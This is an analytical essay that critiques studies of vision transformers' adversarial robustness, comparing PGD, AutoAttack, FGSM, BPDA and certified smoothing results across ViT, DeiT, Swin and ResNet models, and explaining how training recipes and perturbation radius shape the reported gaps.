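Shao and colleagues and Aldahdooh and colleagues both list ImageNet-21k as the pretraining data of ViT-S/16, but there is reason to doubt this. The repository's example command loads ViT-S/16 under its name in timm, a popular library of image classifiers. timm's changelog, copied online as *Recent Changes*, has an entry of October 13, 2020 announcing a first implementation of ViT, with the remark "Currently trying to train". Eight days later, timm released weights for a "small" ViT with 77.86% accuracy, which matches the 77.858% that Aldahdooh and colleagues give for their ViT-S/16. timm added the weights converted from Google's models afterwards. In later release notes, reproduced in openEuler's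 *python timm clean*, timm's maintainer calls the network "my old small model".

So the maintainer of timm, not Google, very probably trained ViT-S/16. It is less certain whether he used ImageNet-21k, but eight days is little time to pretrain on its 14 million images and then fine-tune. If he trained it on ImageNet-1k alone, the 55.4% can't be due to extra data, which would support Shao and colleagues on pretraining. But ViT-S and the two larger ViTs would then differ in both training recipe and dataset, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of size.

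Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to find the old file, because the same model names now load different checkpoints. The maintainer later replaced that file with one for a smaller, DeiT-compatible network, and he changed the default weights of the other ViTs where he had better ones.

Shao and colleagues also found that adding convolutional or tokens-to-token modules to a ViT made it less robust, and they took this as further evidence that the robustness comes from the transformer part. But according to Aldahdooh and colleagues, the tokens-to-token models were trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, with 22 and 64 million parameters. Comparing one of them with Google's ViT-B therefore changes the size, training data and training recipe as well as the first layers.

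### Why ViT-B/16 starts at 75.7%

Two months later, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested three ViTs with the same names and parameter counts, but got different accuracies on clean images for two of them.

| Model | Shao and colleagues | Aldahdooh and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 77.9% | 0.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 81.8% | 6.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 83.1% | 3.9 |

Sampling error can't explain this. With 1,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 1.3 points, so a difference of 6.1 points would be very unusual. A harder sample of images should also have lowered the score of ViT-S/16, which hardly changed.

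Neither paper explains the difference. One possible cause is how the images were scaled before they entered the network. In a copy of timm's later source code on cfanz.cn, the weights converted from Google's models use the "Inception" normalization, which maps pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. Most other ImageNet models use a scaling that maps the same values to between roughly −2.1 and 2.2. If an evaluator applied this second scaling to every model, ViT-B and ViT-L would receive images with about 2.2 times the contrast they were trained on, and their accuracy would probably drop. ViT-S would be unaffected if timm's maintainer trained it with the more common setting. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but nobody has confirmed it.

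If this is what happened, the PGD results for ViT-B and ViT-L come from networks that were given wrongly scaled images. The effect on their robust accuracy is hard to predict, because the wrong scaling enlarges the image's contrast and the perturbation by the same factor. The comparison between ViT-S/16 and the convolutional networks would be least affected. The conclusion most affected would be that making a pure transformer larger doesn't reliably make it more robust, since the two larger models are the ones with unexplained errors on clean images. However, Aldahdooh and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the higher clean accuracies, so it doesn't depend on this anomaly.

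### The case for testing each model under its own recipe

Shao and colleagues deliberately chose separately tuned checkpoints. A training recipe that suits one architecture can hold another back, so they considered it fairer to test the version of each model that had given its designers the best results.

The history of ViT supports them on this, since DeiT's recipe made the same architecture much more accurate. A researcher who used one recipe for both transformers and convolutional networks would have to choose an optimizer, a schedule and an amount of augmentation, and each choice could leave one of the networks poorly trained. Any difference in robustness could then come from that poor training.

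The weakness is that the designers tuned their training recipes for clean accuracy, not robustness, so the recipe that gives a ViT its best clean accuracy can be an arbitrary choice for robustness. For instance, label smoothing trains a network not to be fully confident in the correct label, and blending pairs of images trains it to change its output gradually between them. Both can change how steeply the loss rises near an image without any change to the architecture.

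In the Google study, changing the pretraining data shifted a single architecture's PGD accuracy by up to 12 points, about as much as the widest gap between a ViT and its paired ResNet. Shao and colleagues found a much wider gap, though at a quarter of the perturbation radius, so the Google results can't establish that training explains it. But because training can matter this much, one checkpoint per architecture is too few to attribute a difference to the architecture. Testing several checkpoints of each, trained in different ways, would have kept the fairness that Shao and colleagues wanted and shown how much of the gap remained when the training changed.

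Their design therefore supports the claim that the ViTs available in early 2021 were harder to fool with very small perturbations than most of the available convolutional networks, but it isn't enough to establish "intrinsic robustness".

### Whether pretraining explains the gap

An obvious alternative explanation is that the ViTs were trained on more images. Google pretrained ViT-B and ViT-L on ImageNet-21k, which has eleven times as many images as ImageNet-1k, while most of the convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k. Shao and colleagues argue that if pretraining made models robust, two ResNets pretrained on far more images than the ViTs should have been more robust than ResNets without the extra data. One was pretrained on about 100 million images and the other, ResNet50-swsl, on about 940 million, but neither was more robust.

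The argument holds against the simplest form of the objection, that more images always mean more robustness. It is weaker against subtler forms, because the two networks differ from an ordinary ResNet-50 in more than the amount of data. Researchers at Facebook built them using web photographs, and the initial labels for the larger set were Instagram hashtags. A bigger network then selected and labelled images for the ResNet to learn from, before a final round of training on ImageNet-1k. By contrast, people checked the labels in ImageNet-21k. Noisier labels, learning from another network's output, or a different training recipe could have cancelled a benefit from the extra images. The comparison also does not show how pretraining affects a transformer.

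The Google study tested the effect of extra data on ResNets with better controls. All four of its BiT networks withstood PGD better when trained on the largest dataset than on the smallest, with the same architecture and the same group doing the training. Shao and colleagues' two ResNets are therefore poor evidence that extra data has no effect on convolutional networks in general.

On the narrower question of whether pretraining gave transformers their advantage, the Google results agree with Shao and colleagues, because ViT's lead in those results was clearest without extra data. The ViT-S/16 checkpoint also supports this if its weights really came from ImageNet-1k. Large-scale pretraining is therefore an unlikely source of the gap, although the two ResNets are not the best evidence for that conclusion, and the training recipe remains a possible source.

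Aldahdooh and colleagues soon used this argument, an inference from two unusual ResNets, to justify not matching the training data in their own study. They compared ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k.

### The certified comparison

A model that withstands every attack tried on it may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within some radius can change the model's label for a given image. Shao and colleagues used denoised randomized smoothing for this in the 2022 version.

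Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't alter the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label would get a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the label is guaranteed for every perturbation whose L2 norm is below

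R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, for example, a label that wins 90% of the votes is safe up to R = 0.32, and one that wins about 66% is safe up to R = 0.1. The evaluator estimates p from a finite number of copies, so they use a cautious lower bound on p.

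A classifier trained only on clean images does badly on noisy copies. The "denoised" variant therefore adds a second network that removes most of the noise before the image reaches the classifier. The classifier's weights don't change, so the method works on downloaded checkpoints.

At a radius of 0.1, Shao and colleagues certified 59.4% of images for ViT-S, 51.6% for ConvNeXt-S and 45.8% for ResNet-50. This radius is an L2 norm and isn't comparable with those in the PGD test. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image by 0.001 gives an L2 norm of about 0.39, nearly four times the certified radius. A perturbation of norm 0.1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. The guarantee also covers larger changes concentrated on a few pixels.

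The certificates also apply to the whole procedure, including the denoiser and the vote, and the results depend heavily on how well the classifier handles denoised images. ViT-S classified 64.84% of them correctly and the ResNets 47.78%, a gap of 17 points without any adversary. The certified gap between ViT-S and ResNet-50 is smaller, at 13.6 points. ViT-S loses 5.4 points between denoised accuracy and certified accuracy at 0.1, while ResNet-50 loses 2.0. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since one scores single denoised images and the other a vote, but they provide no evidence that ViT-S has wider safety margins around the images it gets right.

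The transformer here better tolerates the noise and the traces that the denoiser leaves behind. ViT-S drops about 13 points from its clean accuracy on denoised images, while a ResNet-50 that starts in the high seventies drops about 30. This is a real advantage, but it is closer to the corruption robustness that ImageNet-C measures than to adversarial robustness. A fairer test of the margins would use a denoiser and noise level at which both classifiers start from the same accuracy, or train each classifier on noisy images directly.

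## What AutoAttack did to the same models

PGD can miss adversarial examples, so it may have overstated the transformers' lead. Shao and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a stronger attack, on the same models at the same radii. At the smallest radius, every model's robust accuracy dropped. The original ViT-S kept most of its robust accuracy, while Swin, a newer transformer, lost nearly all of it and ended below a ResNet-18.

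### The four attacks

Croce and Hein fixed AutoAttack's settings in advance, so an evaluator can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size. Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its step size as it goes:

1. The first step is twice the radius, enough to carry a pixel value from one limit to the other.
2. The attack reviews its progress at preset checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
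3. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size stayed the same there.
4. After each halving, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far.

APGD takes long steps at first to explore the whole permitted region, then shorter ones to refine the best point it has found. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement. APGD's first step is 60 times as long as the default PGD step in Foolbox, which Shao and colleagues used.

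The first APGD version maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss. If z stands for the scores that the network gives each label before the softmax, then:

CE(x, y) = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient of this loss vanishes as the probability of the correct label approaches one. The second version uses a loss without that weakness, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

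Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 8 and 4, with the first label correct, DLR is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change DLR but makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. DLR is positive only when a wrong label has the highest score.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label t:

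Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator includes the fourth-highest score, z_π4, because with the old denominator the loss would stay at −1 whenever t had the third-highest score and the image was still correctly classified. The attack runs 100 steps for each of the nine wrong labels that score highest on the original image.

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as locally flat and moves towards it. FAB uses the gradients of the scores themselves and often works on models with gradient masking. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random squares of the image, keeps the changes that bring the scores closer to a mistake, and can query the network up to 5,000 times.

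An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail, since a single adversarial example within the radius proves that the network isn't robust there. Combining the attacks also helps because they succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, FAB changed no labels and left accuracy at 79.3%. The two APGD versions reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and all four together to 18.5%.

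Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with defences. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the gap was more than ten points for 13 of them. Some drop was therefore likely for the undefended models too.

### PGD and AutoAttack side by side

The table gives robust accuracy at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. The last column is the AutoAttack score divided by the PGD score.

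| Model | Type | PGD | AutoAttack | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 55.4% | 48.1% | 87% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 48.9% | 39.8% | 81% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 55.1% | 46.6% | 85% |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 48.9% | 30.2% | 62% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 46.6% | 20.4% | 44% |
| DeiT-B, distilled | transformer | 55.6% | 42.7% | 77% |
| Swin-S | transformer | 40.0% | 7.9% | 20% |
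| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 42.4% | 15.9% | 38% |
| SEResNet50 | convolutional | 35.4% | 21.6% | 61% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 28.2% | 13.2% | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 24.9% | 14.3% | 57% |

Shao and colleagues first published many of these results as attack success rates, which they defined as counting only images that the network had initially classified correctly. But the rates must also include errors on clean images, because when the researchers removed the high frequencies from their weakest perturbations, the success rates were only slightly above the clean error rates. One hybrid of ViT and ResNet, for example, had a success rate of 16.9% and a clean error rate of 16.0%. Subtracting the published success rates from 100 therefore gives robust accuracy.

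ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d both have 77.6% accuracy on clean images. ViT-S/16 leads by 27 points under PGD and by 35 under AutoAttack. PGD understated the lead because it missed more adversarial examples on the ResNet than on the ViT, so the difference between these two checkpoints isn't due to a weak attack that favored the transformer.

DeiT-B's lead over the same ResNet, by contrast, shrinks from 18 points to 7, and it only matches SEResNet50, a convolutional network with about a third as many parameters. The smaller DeiT-S does better, keeping a 17-point lead over ResNet50-32x4d.

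Swin computes self-attention only within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers. Under PGD, Swin-S is 12 points ahead of ResNet50-32x4d and 15 ahead of ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack it is 5 and 6 points behind them, and these gaps are too large to be chance with 1,000 images. The larger Swin models do even worse, at 2.4% for Swin-B and 4.3% for Swin-L.

Shao and colleagues blame Swin's windows, which limit how far attention reaches. Swin uses most of DeiT's training recipe, so the gap between DeiT-S (30.2%) and the similarly sized Swin-T (6.8%) gives this explanation some support. However, Swin also starts from much smaller patches and merges them in stages, which could also explain the gap. The convolutional ConvNeXt-S has about as many parameters as Swin-S and a similar training recipe. The two are nearly tied under PGD, but ConvNeXt-S keeps twice as much accuracy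 as the transformer under AutoAttack.

Most of the evidence that convolutional or tokens-to-token modules make a ViT less robust also comes from AutoAttack. Under PGD, ViT-B/16 scores 48.9%, the version with a ResNet front end 45.5%, and T2T-ViT-24, a tokens-to-token model, 47.7%. Those differences could be due to chance. Under AutoAttack, the scores are 39.8%, 27.7% and 20.8%. The paper's text reports a 20-point drop for the ResNet front end, but it measures from ViT-S/16's AutoAttack score. Compared with ViT-B/16, the drop is 12 points.

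### What remains at larger radii

The differences between models nearly disappear before the perturbation reaches one and a half grey levels. These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Model | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 46.6 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 20.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
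| ResNet50-32x4d | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| ViT-SAM-B/32 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 9.7 | 0.8 |

At a perturbation size of 0.003, about three quarters of a grey level, the best original ViT has 8.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. ViT-S/16's lead over ResNet50-32x4d falls from 35 points to 6. PGD is also much less reliable than at 0.001, even on the original ViT. ViT-S/16 has 24.6% accuracy under PGD, four times its accuracy under AutoAttack.

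At a perturbation radius of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, the best model in the study classifies only 8 of 1,000 images correctly. The radii of 0.031 and above used in other 2021 studies are therefore far too large to reveal differences between these models.

Shao and colleagues also tried ADef, an attack that slightly bends the image instead of perturbing its pixel values. ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy, and four convolutional networks kept 10.8% to 11.8%. Shao and colleagues describe this as consistent with the results of the other attacks, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

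### The same architecture with different training

The two most robust models at 0.003 and 0.005 are ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It is meant to improve accuracy on new images and uses no adversarial examples.

ViT-SAM-B/16 and DeiT-B have the same number of layers, the same width and about 87 million parameters. Both were trained only on ImageNet-1k, DeiT-B with heavy data augmentation and the SAM model without it. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, DeiT-B keeps 20.4% accuracy and the SAM model keeps 59.8%. Training alone accounts for this 39-point gap, which is larger than the 35-point lead of ViT-S/16 over ResNet50-32x4d. On clean images, DeiT-B is more accurate, at 81.3% against 76.7%.

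Distillation from a convolutional teacher also has a large effect. The distilled DeiT-B keeps 42.7%, more than twice as much as the ordinary DeiT-B.

If one architecture can score anywhere from 20% to 60% depending on its training, then training may explain a ViT's 35-point lead over a ResNet. A fair test would also need a ResNet trained with SAM. Shao and colleagues didn't attack one, so their results can't show whether SAM helps transformers more than convolutional networks.

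### Why PGD missed so many adversarial examples

One cause is that Foolbox's PGD takes too short a path for about a third of the pixel values to reach the end of their allowed range that would do more damage. Even if the gradient's sign never changed, a value would on average end eight ninths of the way from its original position to that limit. For a network that is nearly linear over such a short distance, the attack would do about as much damage as a perfect attack with a radius of 0.00089 instead of 0.001.

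A rough estimate of the short path's effect assumes that accuracy falls at a steady rate as the radius grows. ResNet-18 loses 45 points of accuracy under PGD, so the missing ninth would remove nearly 6 more. AutoAttack removed 11 more than PGD, so the short path could explain about half of the difference. By the same calculation, it could explain about 3 of 7 points for ViT-S/16, but only 4 of 26 for DeiT-B and 5 of 32 for Swin-S. The assumptions are crude, and the short path would matter more if the gradient changed sign along the way. Still, something else probably went wrong on DeiT-B and Swin-S.

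Saturated cross-entropy is known to make PGD fail in other networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, without any defence, to tell filled from empty bubbles on voting ballots, which the networks did almost perfectly. On a ResNet-20, the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD for all 500 filled bubbles they tested. A version of the DLR loss adapted to two classes solved the problem.

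An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels and an accuracy near 80% is much less likely to be that confident. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless rounding destroys it. Saturation also fits the results poorly, because DeiT's training recipe discourages extreme confidence, yet DeiT-B is one of the models on which PGD failed most. Nobody has shown that saturation affected the models in this comparison.

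Label smoothing, which is part of DeiT's recipe, is a more plausible cause. It replaces the target of 100% for the correct label with a lower value and spreads the rest over all labels:

target for label k = (1 − α) · yₖ + α/K

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, K is the number of labels, and α sets the amount of smoothing. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9 and no adversarial examples. At a radius of 8 grey levels, it kept about 75% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. APGD with cross-entropy cut that to 6.9%, and an attack with carefully chosen starting points cut it to 0.15%. Changing PGD's loss but not its steps left accuracy at 74%, so cross-entropy wasn't the problem. Fu, Chen and colleagues think the gradient near the original image points in a poor direction, and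 that larger steps or different starting points let the attack move away from that area.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more specific explanation. An attack must lower the correct label's score relative to the highest wrong one, so the useful gradient is the sum of two parts, one that lowers the correct score and one that raises the wrong score. Smoothing makes the wrong labels' scores flatter around the image, so the first part dominates and the attack can miss a direction in which a wrong score would soon overtake the correct one. In their experiment, smoothing with α = 0.5 raised a standardly trained network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.9%. An attack that follows the two parts separately brought it back to 0%.

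Both experiments used far more smoothing than DeiT, for which Touvron and colleagues set α to 0.1. Fu, Chen and colleagues saw a marked effect only above 0.3. But they used a radius of 8 grey levels, about 31 times 0.001, and a weak masking effect that vanishes at that radius could still matter at 0.001, which is about a quarter of a grey level. The effect also depends on the rest of the training. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, combined smoothing with one-step adversarial training and large random starts, and raised PGD accuracy from 0% to about 75%. When they trained with ten-step attacks instead, the effect was much smaller.

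Mixup, the blending of image pairs in DeiT's training recipe, also makes the network less certain. It might therefore mislead PGD in a similar way, though this is a conjecture for the models here.

The comparison gives some indirect support to the idea that the training recipe is to blame. ConvNeXt-S is convolutional and loses 62% of its PGD score, so large losses aren't limited to transformers. Its recipe is close to that of DeiT-B and Swin-S, which lose 56% and 80%. But ResNet-18 also loses 43%, and its recipe very probably used neither smoothing nor Mixup, so those methods can't explain all of the losses.

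Shao and colleagues report only combined AutoAttack scores, but separate results for each component would help explain why DeiT-B's accuracy fell to about 20%. The likely cause would be the step size if APGD with cross-entropy alone lowered accuracy that far, or the loss if only the targeted DLR version did. Either is possible. On a CIFAR-10 defence that combines adversarial training with smoothed labels, Croce and Hein found that APGD with cross-entropy left 71.4% accuracy and targeted DLR left 37.5%. Retraining DeiT-B without label smoothing and Mixup would then test directly whether the training recipe contributed to the drop.

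### The loss curves offered as proof of convergence

Shao and colleagues considered the objection that PGD had not run long enough on the ViT. They plotted the cross-entropy loss against the number of PGD steps for ViT-S/16 and ResNet-18, at radii of 0.01 and 0.03. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value than the ResNet's, so they concluded that the ViT's better robustness was "not caused by insufficient attack optimization".

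A flat curve suggests that more steps of the same attack would achieve little, but it can't show that the attack has found the highest loss within the radius. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes. The loss tended to level off early whatever the step size, and APGD always reached a higher loss.

The heights of two networks' loss curves are also hard to compare, because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose an attack fools two networks, and the correct label scores 6 points below the winning label on one and 3 points below on the other. With only two labels in contention, the losses are about 6.0 and 3.0, although the attack succeeded equally on both. At a radius of 0.01, PGD already reduces accuracy to 1.0% on ViT-S/16 and 0.1% on ResNet-18, so the ViT's lower curve there mostly reflects how far the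 wrong labels outscore the correct ones.

At a radius of 0.003, AutoAttack fools ViT-S/16 on at least 18.6% of the test images that PGD left correctly classified. PGD may have converged on the ViT, but it missed many adversarial examples. At 0.001 the figure is only 7.3%, and the ViT still leads the ResNets under AutoAttack, which is better evidence than the curves. The curves also leave out DeiT-B and Swin-S, for which the objection turned out to be most serious.

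A large drop in accuracy under a stronger attack can be a sign of gradient masking, but it can also happen without masking if the first attack was weak. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 43% accuracy under FGSM at 8 grey levels and 0% under PGD. The paper also uses a more specific test, which plots the loss along the gradient direction. On an ordinary undefended network the loss rises quickly and stays high, whereas on a network with masked gradients it rises sharply near the image and then falls again. Such plots for DeiT-B and Swin-S would help show whether their gradients were masked or the PGD attack used too few steps.

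AutoAttack's scores are upper limits on robustness as well. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own and lowered the accuracy of 17 defended CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.4 points, which suggests that AutoAttack had missed few adversarial examples on those networks. But all 17 were convolutional, and transformers can also lose gradient information in the softmax inside self-attention, which only later attacks were designed to get around.

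## The study that found no advantage, and why the radius matters

Under AutoAttack, the original ViTs kept a clear lead at a perturbation radius of a quarter of a grey level, but very little of it at larger radii. In April 2021, Mahmood and colleagues had already tested much larger perturbations (about 8 and 16 grey levels) and concluded that vision transformers are "just as vulnerable" to white-box attacks as other models.

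### The models and the six attacks

The study tested attacks on eight networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Four were vision transformers: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-R50, a hybrid of ViT and a ResNet-50. The other four were BiT-M-R50x1, BiT-M-R101x3, ResNet-56 and ResNet-164. For ImageNet, it used seven networks, mostly larger ones, including versions of ViT-L/16 for 224-pixel and 512-pixel images. The ViTs and BiT networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but the ordinary ResNets were not.

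Each attack covered 1,000 correctly classified images, at a radius of 0.031 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.062 on ImageNet. The researchers ran FGSM, PGD with 20 steps of a twentieth of the radius, APGD with the cross-entropy loss only, and three other attacks:

- MIM, the momentum iterative method, takes steps of the same size as PGD but follows a running total of all gradients so far, which carries it over small bumps in the loss.
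- C&W looks for a small perturbation that makes a wrong label win by a set margin. The paper's formula minimizes the L2 norm, but the listed settings (30 steps of a twentieth of the radius) suggest PGD run with C&W's loss.
- BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, is a variant of PGD for networks whose gradients are missing or useless.

C&W and APGD reduced accuracy to 0.0% on every model and dataset, 23 cases in all. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, under the other four attacks.

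| Dataset | Model | FGSM | BPDA | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/32 | 37.9 | 17.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 39.5 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 56.3 | 28.7 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-R50 | 40.8 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-M-R50x1 | 66.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-M-R101x3 | 85.2 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 23.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
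| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 29.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 (224) | 27.9 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 (512) | 29.8 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | BiT-M-R50x1 | 28.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | BiT-M-R152x4 | 60.9 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 18.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

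A score of zero on 1,000 images means that the true score is very probably below 0.3%, so the architectures cannot differ meaningfully at these radii.

On the CIFAR datasets, some ViTs kept up to 5.9% accuracy under PGD and MIM, while the BiT networks kept none. ViT-L/16's 5.9% is too high to be chance, but APGD removed it, so the weaker attacks had missed adversarial examples. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps as well as the radius, because one model's accuracy can fall more slowly than another's even if both reach zero. ViT-L/16 may be slightly harder to attack in this sense, but an attacker would need only some extra computation to succeed.

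### Why FGSM ranks the models wrongly

A BiT network keeps the most accuracy under FGSM on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R101x3 keeps 85.2% and the best ViT 56.3%. On ImageNet, BiT-M-R152x4 keeps 60.9% and the best ViT 29.8%. The ordinary ResNets, which are also convolutional, come last on both. But PGD reduces every BiT network and ResNet in the table to 0.0%, so the high FGSM scores reflect only how poorly a single gradient step works against the larger BiT networks.

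A comparison with the Google study shows how badly FGSM can fail at a larger radius. At one grey level, FGSM reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-152x4 pretrained on ImageNet-21k to 47.2%, which means the network still classified about 56% of the images it originally got right. Mahmood and colleagues allowed changes 16 times as large, yet the same kind of network still classified 60.9% of the images it originally got right. Real robustness can't increase with the radius, because every perturbation within one grey level is also within 16. FGSM must have missed many adversarial examples at the larger radius that it would have found at the smaller one.

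This can happen because FGSM always moves by the full radius. Suppose a network gives the right label when a pixel value is 0.50, a wrong label between 0.51 and 0.54, and the right label again above 0.54. FGSM succeeds with a radius of 0.02 but fails with a radius of 0.062, because it skips the values that produce the wrong label. PGD takes small steps, so it can stop at one of those values.

Mahmood and colleagues also mapped the labels that each network gives as an image moves along its gradient and along a random direction. For BiT-M-R152x4, the map of their ImageNet example has a single colour, meaning that the network never misclassified the image. They link this to the network's size, citing earlier work in which larger networks resisted attacks better. But moving along the gradient is FGSM with a growing step, so the only attack direction the map covers is the one FGSM searches, and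 PGD fooled this network on all 1,000 images.

The same design can rank very differently under FGSM on different datasets. BiT-M-R101x3 has the highest FGSM score of the eight networks on CIFAR-10 and the lowest on CIFAR-100, where it scores 1.2% and the smaller BiT-M-R50x1 scores 36.0%. Mahmood and colleagues don't comment on the 1.2%. It may reflect a quirk of one training run. A typing error is less likely, since the same network's BPDA score is also unusually low, at 0.4%.

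A ranking should treat a model's score under each attack as an upper bound on the model's robustness and use the lowest score, as *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, does. In this study, every model's lowest score is zero.

### The check for gradient masking

Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to make sure that no part of the transformer, including self-attention, was masking the gradient. BPDA was designed for defences that, for example, round pixel values before classifying the image. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no information through it. BPDA runs the real network forwards but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.

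A standard ViT has no layer of this kind. The researchers show in their own supplement that each of the transformer's operations is differentiable. BPDA therefore has nothing obvious to replace, and without a replacement it is a version of PGD.

BPDA was a weaker attack than PGD here, leaving the models with higher accuracy in all 23 cases. Its settings may explain why. The supplement lists 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.5, which is 16 times the CIFAR radius and 8 times the ImageNet radius. If each step moves every pixel value by 0.5 and the attack then cuts the change back to the radius, every value ends at one of its two limits, and the attack never tries the values in between.

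Results from adversarially trained versions of the same networks fit this explanation. The loss of such networks is usually closer to linear, so large jumps should harm the attack less. One adversarially trained ViT-L/16 kept 33.7% accuracy under BPDA and 55.4% under PGD, the reverse of the usual order.

The BPDA scores therefore can't be used to rank the models or rule out masking. The zeros under C&W and APGD are better evidence, because masking can't have inflated a score of zero. But this argument holds only at the radii that Mahmood and colleagues tested. At 0.001, some models retain some accuracy, and masking could inflate their scores.

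### How both studies can be right

Shao and colleagues reported their widest gaps between models at a radius of 0.001, where some models fail on most images and others don't. At 0.062, all of the models fail on nearly every image.

An example with two imaginary models shows how much depends on this choice. Both classify 80% of clean images correctly. Model P loses half of its remaining accuracy with every 0.001 of radius, and model Q with every 0.0005:

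P(ε) = 80 · 2^(−ε/0.001)  and  Q(ε) = 80 · 2^(−ε/0.0005)

| Radius | P | Q | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74.6% | 69.6% | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 |
| 0.002 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 15.0 |
| 0.004 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1 |
| 0.062 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The difference between P's and Q's accuracy is 80(x − x²), where x is 2^(−ε/0.001). It is largest, at 20 points, when x is one half, which happens at a radius of 0.001. A researcher who tests 1,000 images at 0.01 or above finds no advantage. The ratio of their accuracies keeps growing with the radius. P is twice as accurate as Q at 0.001 and 16 times as accurate at 0.004, although the difference there is less than 5 points.

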